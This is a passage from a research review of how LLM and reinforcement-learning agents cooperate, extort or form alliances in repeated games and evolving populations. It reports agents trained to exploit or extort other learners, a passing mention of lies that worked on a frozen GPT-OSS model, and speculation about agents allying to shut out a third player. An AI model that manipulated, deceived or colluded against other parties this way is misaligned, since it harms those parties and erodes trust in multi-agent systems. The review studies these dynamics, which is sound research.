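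The agent trained by predictive policy improvement earned about 0.9 per round this way, slightly less than the 1 it would have earned from mutual cooperation. It took the larger share of a smaller total. The A2C agent earned about 1.25 from its own frozen opponent, but its play was irregular. Weis and colleagues suspect it had found a complicated trick that worked against that opponent. The lies that worked on GPT-OSS likewise exploited a weakness that training had uncovered in one frozen model.

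Next, two extortioners trained against each other. Two copies of the simple extortioner above would end in permanent defection, because neither cooperates again after mutual defection. But the trained agents could still adapt, and each responded to the other's pressure to cooperate by cooperating more as the game went on. The weight updates then strengthened this response, and agents trained by predictive policy improvement reached mutual cooperation. The A2C agents also moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later fell back into defection, depending on the random seed.

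In the full training mixture, an agent plays against random strategies, which keeps it adaptable, and against other learners, which rewards it for using their adaptability. Partway through this training, agents still tried to extort one another at the start of a game but cooperated more later. They mostly defected against fixed opponents that did not reciprocate.

Two changes to the training led to mutual defection instead. In the first, the agents played only against another learner, with no random strategies. For predictive policy improvement, this change also replaced the games in the initial training data with random moves, so the missing random strategies may not be the only cause. In the second, the agents were told at the start of the game either their opponent's exact probabilities or that it was a learner. They no longer had to infer anything from the record, so an opponent had little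 to gain by trying to influence them through its moves.

This seems awkward for alliances, because a player needs to tell its co-players apart. A name or seat number is enough for that but doesn't show how a co-player will behave, so a player could recognise B and C and still have to learn from the record which of them keeps promises.

### Past versions and random strategies

In both studies, half of the training games were against opponents that were not currently learning. Ordinary training still ended in greed when Piche and colleagues used past versions of the agent as these opponents, but it ended in cooperation when Weis and colleagues used random fixed strategies.

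A plausible reason is that the random strategies were more diverse. Past versions all descend from one model, so once that model becomes greedy, its recent versions mostly defect, and the best response to a player that always defects is to defect. The random strategies don't change as the learner becomes greedier, so it still meets some opponents that reward cooperation and others that it can exploit, and it still benefits from telling them apart.

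On this view, a pool of past versions can preserve a skill that one of them learned, but can't add a skill that none of them had. That would fit Baker's experiments, where past versions mattered alongside shared rewards. It would also fit the use of opponent pools to counter cycling.

The comparison can't establish this, because almost everything else differed. One study trained language models with billions of weights for games of 10 rounds, and the other trained tiny networks for games of 100. The payoffs and algorithms also differed. An extortioner has time to profit from an opponent's adaptation in 100 rounds, but may not in 10. Weis and colleagues also removed the random strategies without replacing them with past versions. A direct test would train the same model on the same game with each kind of pool.

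Weis and colleagues suggest that language models could learn to cooperate this way, since they already adapt in context and have trained on varied behaviour. The results from Piche and colleagues give reason to doubt this, because their models had both advantages from the start and ordinary training still made them greedy. The models may have been too weak at working out what their opponents would do, or training against a narrow range of opponents may have eroded that ability.

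### Shaping an opponent that learns between games

An opponent that changes its weights is vulnerable in another way. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) paired two copies of Gemma 2 2B in games of 20 rounds. One was a naive learner, which updated its weights after every game and saw only the latest moves. The other, trained with ShapeLLM, updated only after a series of five games and saw a running count of all outcomes. It could therefore learn how its own play changed the opponent's later behaviour.

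In the prisoner's dilemma, two naive learners ended up defecting and earned 1 each. The shaper earned 3.96 and its opponent earned 0.10. During training, the shaper first cooperated less, then held its cooperation steady long enough to keep the opponent cooperating, and finally stopped cooperating almost entirely.

The victim would have earned more by always defecting. A player that responded well to the record of past play would soon stop cooperating on such terms, so an extortioner has to leave it enough to make cooperation worthwhile. The naive learner's habit of cooperating was in its weights, so it kept cooperating in the test games after training had stopped. Training can therefore leave a frozen model with a habit that benefits its former opponent more than itself.

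Shaping can help both players when their interests agree. In Stag Hunt, pairs of naive learners usually settled on the safe but poor outcome and averaged 1.30 each. When a shaper played a naive learner, both earned 3.96.

### What a third player changes

In all these games, two players who cooperate harm nobody else, but in Odd One Out, two players who cooperate by taking turns leave the third with nothing. A training method that produces cooperation in two-player games might therefore produce an alliance of two in a three-player game, or cooperation among all three, or neither.

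For Advantage Alignment, the mathematics gives a partial answer. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, extended the rule to any number of players by adding up the co-players' advantages. Player i's credit becomes

Aᵢ(t) + βγ × Hᵢ(t) × (sum of the co-players' advantages).

In a simulation of climate investment with five companies and three investors, the method produced more total wealth than the standard methods used for comparison. Everyone in that simulation can gain from less climate damage.

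Alliance games over a fixed prize are different. One player's gain is the others' loss, so all the advantages add up to zero and the co-players' sum is simply −Aᵢ(t). The credit is then

Aᵢ(t) × [1 − βγHᵢ(t)].

The extra term can weaken, strengthen or reverse the player's ordinary update, but it can't favour B over C, because the sum doesn't change when A's move shifts part of the prize from C to B. To produce alliances in such a game, the rule would have to track separately how each co-player had treated the agent.

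The route through extortion has a clearer parallel in three-player games, because two players can extort the third. In *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas*, Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014) derive strategies that let allies fix the relation between their own average payoff and the outsiders', whatever the outsiders do. In a game where each of three players can put 1 unit into a pool that is doubled and split equally among all three, everyone earns 1 if all contribute and 0 if nobody does.

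Suppose two allies want the outsider to earn half their average payoff. They can do this by contributing with probabilities that depend only on the last round, such as 75% after everyone contributed and 0 after nobody did. If the outsider always contributes, it earns about 0.43 per round and the allies earn about 0.86 each. If it never contributes, all three end up with 0. An outsider that adapts well in context would presumably learn to contribute, just as the frozen agent gave in to its extortioner.

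Extortion gives the allies a larger share here, but a smaller payoff than the 1 each they would earn if all three players always contributed. The alliance does make stronger extortion possible, since a single extortioner in this game can claim at most four times the average payoff of the other two, while two allies face no such limit. However, Hilbe and colleagues assume that the allies have already agreed on a strategy, so their result doesn't show that learners would form an alliance on their own.

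Some experiments with more players do not let players choose their allies. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) trains language models to play games with hidden roles, but the rules assign the sides. The players on the trained side share one set of weights, while the other players follow fixed policies.

*Leading the Pack*, which trained shapers against naive learners, comes closer. A single shaper exploited its co-players in every three-player game but succeeded less consistently as the number of players grew. In the three-player prisoner's dilemma, each cooperator gives every other player 2 points and loses 1 itself. If two players defect while the third cooperates, the defectors score 3 each and the cooperator scores 0, whereas all three score 1 if everyone defects. Two shapers can therefore exploit the same cooperator without cooperating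 with each other.

The shapers did divide roles in some other games. In three-player versions of Stag Hunt and a commons game, where success required two cooperators, one shaper cooperated while the other defected and benefited without contributing. The training method encouraged this because it kept the most successful groups of shapers from each generation and never had shapers from different groups play together. A shaper could therefore succeed by making a sacrifice for its partner, whereas an independent learner that maximises its own reward would not be rewarded for doing so.

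## Does revising prompts or replacing agents between games bring back the effects of training?

Revising prompts or replacing agents between games partly brings back the effects of training. When researchers keep a model's weights fixed but copy successful strategies from one game to the next, cooperation grows over the generations with some models and collapses with others, as it can in training. But these studies measure cooperation across a whole population, and two players cannot choose to help each other at a third's expense in any of the games. The results are therefore evidence about cooperation in general, not about alliances.

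### How copying differs from a gradient update

Suppose 12 copies of a frozen model each write a strategy and then play by it. The experimenter discards the six copies with the lowest scores, puts the other six copies' strategies into the prompts of six new copies, and asks the new copies to write their own. Each agent still adapts only in context, but selection by score now determines which text reaches the next game.

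The population as a whole can change in the same way as a learner. If agents copy strategies in proportion to their scores, then

new share = old share × (strategy's average score / population's average score).

If a quarter of the agents follow a strategy that scores 12 when the average is 10, that strategy grows to 30% of the population. Repeating this in small steps gives the replicator equation, which also described how a single learner shifts its probabilities in Matching Pennies. A population can therefore follow the same path as one player in training, even if none of its agents learn.

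The training method that Piche and colleagues used gives each round its own credit, so it can reinforce one good move in an otherwise poor game. Selection instead keeps or discards a whole strategy based on its total score, so a strategy that is kept can retain parts that did harm.

They also differ in where new behaviour comes from. Selection only changes how common existing strategies are. New ones appear when a model rewrites an old one, and the model may favour whatever its original training favoured. A written strategy is also limited to what fits in the text and what the model can follow. Such text may still help, as it seemed to when Yan and colleagues described a trained Diplomacy player's behaviour to an untrained one.

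### Twelve agents and ten generations

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) applied this kind of selection to three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o. Each generation had 12 agents running on the same model, and each agent started with 10 units. The agents played 12 rounds in pairs. In each round, one member of each pair could give units to the other, who received twice the amount given. Agents alternated between giving and receiving. The average final balance is 10 units if nobody gives and 30,720 if every donor always gives everything.

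A donor gets nothing back directly, so cooperation depends on reputation, with agents helping those who have helped others. Before giving, the donor saw what share of its resources the recipient had given in the previous round, what the recipient's partner had given in the round before that, and so on for up to three rounds. Seeing more than the recipient's last donation helps a donor distinguish selfishness from justified punishment, since a recipient who gave little may have been paired with someone who had also given little.

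After the game, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents saw the survivors' strategies and final scores, and the prompt told them to modify this advice to create their own. This continued for 10 generations, with five runs per model. In a variant, donors could also punish, spending some of their own units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. The donation figures below come from each model's best run without punishment:

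| Model | Change in average donation per generation | Encounters with punishment, when allowed | Effect of allowing punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +4.35% | 0.06% | Resources rose |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | +1.23% | 14.29% | Resources fell sharply |
| GPT-4o | −1.65% | 1.65% | Little change |

Wealth differed greatly between the models. In a short conference version of the study, Vallinder and Hughes (2025) plot average resources on a scale that reaches 6,000 units for Claude, 600 for Gemini and 40 for GPT-4o. Several Gemini runs improved for a while and then crashed. Claude's strategies became more elaborate. One from the first generation opened with a donation of 40%, while one from the tenth opened with 62%, weighted the three previous donations differently and gave less to anyone who had recently given under 24%.

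However, cooperation failed to develop in two of Claude's five runs. The first generation gave 44% and 47% on average in those two runs, and 50%, 53% and 54% in the three successful ones. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society may need to start above some threshold for cooperation to develop, which would resemble the dependence on starting points that Hughes and colleagues found in Odd One Out. But with only five runs, the two failures would have the two lowest starting points by chance one time in ten.

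The effect of punishment on Claude is also hard to explain, because a rate of 0.06% is only about four punishments in 7,200 encounters. Either the threat alone was enough, or some of the improvement was luck.

### Was it selection or rewriting?

Cooperation could have risen without any selection. In Claude's best run, new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while GPT-4o's new agents were often less generous. Half the population changed each generation. If new Claude agents gave about 8.7% more than the survivors, they would produce the whole 4.35% rise, even if the experimenter had picked the survivors at random. (This assumes that survivors don't change their own donations.)

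The evidence for selection is weaker. More generous agents had the advantage in six of the ten generations of Claude's best run and in two of GPT-4o's. Six is close to the five expected by chance, and Vallinder and Hughes describe the effect as quite weak. A better test would be to pass on the strategies of randomly chosen agents and check whether donations still rose. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) includes a neutral condition like this in a different experiment. Its agents can't improve their strategies by reasoning about the market's rules because they don't know them.

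This problem matters for any comparison with training. If the model's own rewriting produces the rise, the experiment mostly shows a tendency already in the weights, brought out gradually over ten generations. Reinforcement learning can reverse such a tendency, as it did in the prisoner's dilemma for the models Piche and colleagues trained.

The later studies use other games, so none of them directly replicates the donor-game result. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* tested 50 GPT-4o agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The agents had prompts in English, French and Hindi, which the researchers copied and mutated over 100 generations. Cooperation persisted in all three languages and in every network of players tested, so GPT-4o's decline in the donor game is not a general property of the model. Cooperation may be easier to sustain in a repeated prisoner's dilemma because players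 can respond directly to a partner's last move instead of relying on reputation.

The donor game was designed to prevent that kind of direct repayment. Because agents alternate roles, each has only six possible partners over 12 rounds and must meet at least one of them again, although Vallinder and Hughes say that no agent ever meets an earlier partner. But the prompt includes no separate record of two agents' past dealings, so a donor has little chance to build a partnership.

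### Larger groups

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had models write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and then simulated which strategies would spread. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tested newer models and found that a bias towards cooperation persisted in populations of 12.

The results were much worse in large groups. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe strategies with either a "Collective" or a "Selfish" attitude. Each model then turned its descriptions into code. They collected 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game, or 9,216 in all. The code can respond to earlier rounds, but the model takes no further part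 in the game.

They then simulated 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. In every generation, users played in groups of 4 or 64 and compared their results with those of a randomly chosen peer. A user copied the peer's model and attitude with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × payoff gap)),

where the payoff gap is the peer's payoff minus the user's own and β sets the strength of selection. With β = 1 and payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, a user copies a peer who did 0.1 better 52% of the time and a peer who did 0.1 worse 48% of the time. This is a slight bias, but the simulation ran for 2,000 generations. Users who switched did not inherit the peer's exact strategy. They drew a new one from the set for that model and attitude.

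The table gives averages from the last 100 generations of 100 runs. Welfare is 0% at the lowest total payoff the game allows and 100% at the highest.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

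The public goods game shows why group size matters. Each contribution of 1 unit is doubled and split equally among the group, so a contributor gets back half a unit in a group of 4 but only about 0.03 units in a group of 64. Small groups also differ more from one another. If half the users are Collective, about 1 in 16 groups of 4 consists entirely of Collective users, compared with about 1 in 18 quintillion groups of 64. Users in these all-Collective groups do well together and attract imitators.

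The February version of *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) reported that newer models tended to produce worse outcomes than older ones when agents put their own gain first. *Evolutionary Dynamics* notes that this seems to conflict with its own result, and suggests that the selection method or population size might explain the difference. The main text of the later version compares three recent models and doesn't repeat the claim about newer and older ones.

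Long-run averages could also hide cycles, since a 40% share of Collective users might mean that the share stayed near 40% or that it kept rising and falling. The standard error across runs was only about 1 percentage point, so the runs probably did not split into almost entirely Collective and almost entirely Selfish populations. But a population that went from cooperation to defection and back within 100 generations, as in the evolutionary models of the prisoner's dilemma, would give the same average. Researchers would need to plot individual runs over time to detect such cycles.

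Players in these games are anonymous and see only how many others cooperated in the last round. They can respond to that number, but they can't reward one player and punish another.

### One table or many

The donor-game and large-group studies selected among written strategies. Huynh and colleagues instead calculated, without replacing any agents, which of five models would spread if users imitated whichever model earned more. The payoffs came from their collective-risk game, in which six players pay into a pool and may lose everything if it falls short.

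At a single table, a player who contributes less than the others earns more than they do on average, provided there is some chance of keeping the money. All six share the same pool and the same risk, so their earnings differ only because their contributions do. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 90% and one Qwen3-235B plays with five copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Each Gemini contributes its usual 20 units, while Qwen contributes 18 because it skips the last round. The pool reaches 118, 2 short of its target. The players now have a 10% chance of keeping what they have left, so Qwen averages 2.2 units from its remaining 22, and each Gemini averages 2 from its remaining 20. If all six players had been Gemini, the pool would have reached its target and each would have kept 20 units.

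If the whole population plays in one group, imitation responds only to the difference between 2.2 and 2. Huynh and colleagues found that selection in a population of six favoured Qwen. At 90% risk, they calculated that groups would then reach the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if users chose among the five models at random. In a population of 30 playing in random groups of six, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk, because agents could do better than those in failing groups. A population of seven or eight was enough to produce this change. At low risk, selection favoured Qwen in populations of both six and 30.

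This doesn't contradict the results for groups of 64, because those games had more players, while here the game always has six and only the surrounding population grows. Selection can favour cooperation when successful groups have less successful ones to outperform.

The winner also depends on the strength of selection. Huynh and colleagues also set β = 1, but they measured payoffs in units of money, so a user copies a peer who earned 2 units more about 88% of the time. Their winners stayed the same under stronger selection but changed under weak selection, and removing one of the candidate models could also change the result.

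Experimenters can also select whole groups. Suppose one group in the public goods game has three contributors and one defector, and another has one contributor and three defectors. In the first group, the contributors earn 1.5 each and the defector earns 2.5. In the second, the contributor earns 0.5 and the defectors earn 1.5 each. Across both groups, defectors average 1.75 and contributors 1.25, so individual selection favours defection. But the first group averages 1.75 per agent and the second 1.25, so replacing the second group with a copy of the first, which earns more, raises the number of contributors from four to six out of eight.

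*Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* (Celiktemel et al., 2026) compared individual and group selection on language-model prompts. According to Huynh and colleagues' summary, prompts collapsed into defection under individual selection but remained prosocial under group selection.

### What selection might do to alliances

Selecting whole tables of three would not produce alliances in a game over a fixed prize, because every table divides the same total and none does better than another. The experimenter would have to select pairs within a table, much as *Leading the Pack* selected groups of shapers.

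Individual selection could spread an alliance strategy and then remove the alliances. Suppose players meet in random groups of three to share a prize of 1, and a share s of a large population follows a strategy of allying with its own kind. When exactly two such players meet, they recognise each other and take half the prize each. In every other group, all three players get 1/3. The average payoffs are

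alliance player: 1/3 + s(1 − s)/3

any other player: (1 − s²)/3.

Alliance players earn s/3 more than everyone else, where s is their share of the population. This advantage is close to zero when they are rare, the same obstacle that independent learners faced in Gifting. Once there are enough of them, the advantage is large enough for selection to spread their strategy. Alliances are most common when two-thirds of the population follows it, and 44% of groups then contain one. When everyone follows it, there are no outsiders left, so every player earns 1/3 again.

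Three such players would need a way to decide which of them to exclude if they were to keep forming alliances, perhaps using their names or past games. The calculation also assumes that allies never betray each other. A player that signaled like an ally and then took the whole prize could spread next, much as defectors return to a population of unconditional cooperators.

Agents can use group labels to decide whom to exclude. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups divided points over ten rounds. Members did not leave on their own to join a richer group, even when moving was free. With the weaker models, however, many joined when the richer group invited them first. This is a little like accepting an outsider's offer in the majority game, but the researchers assigned the original groups and did not test selection between generations.

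An agent that carried written notes from one game to the next could recognise a former ally or traitor, as long as the players kept the same names. It could then choose its allies and open the new game differently without any change in its weights. The strategies passed between generations in the donor game were general advice, such as how much to give first, and did not identify which players had kept their promises.

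Jones and Hauert (2026), in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, tested a related kind of memory. They gave groups of three agents no context from earlier turns, but let them send messages and edit a shared store of text that gradually decayed. The agents cooperated without being told to and developed ways to manage the store. Text outside the context window can therefore preserve habits that the agents would otherwise forget. A test of alliances would replace the shared store with private notes, add a prize to compete for, and compare each agent's choice of partners with and without its notes from earlier games.
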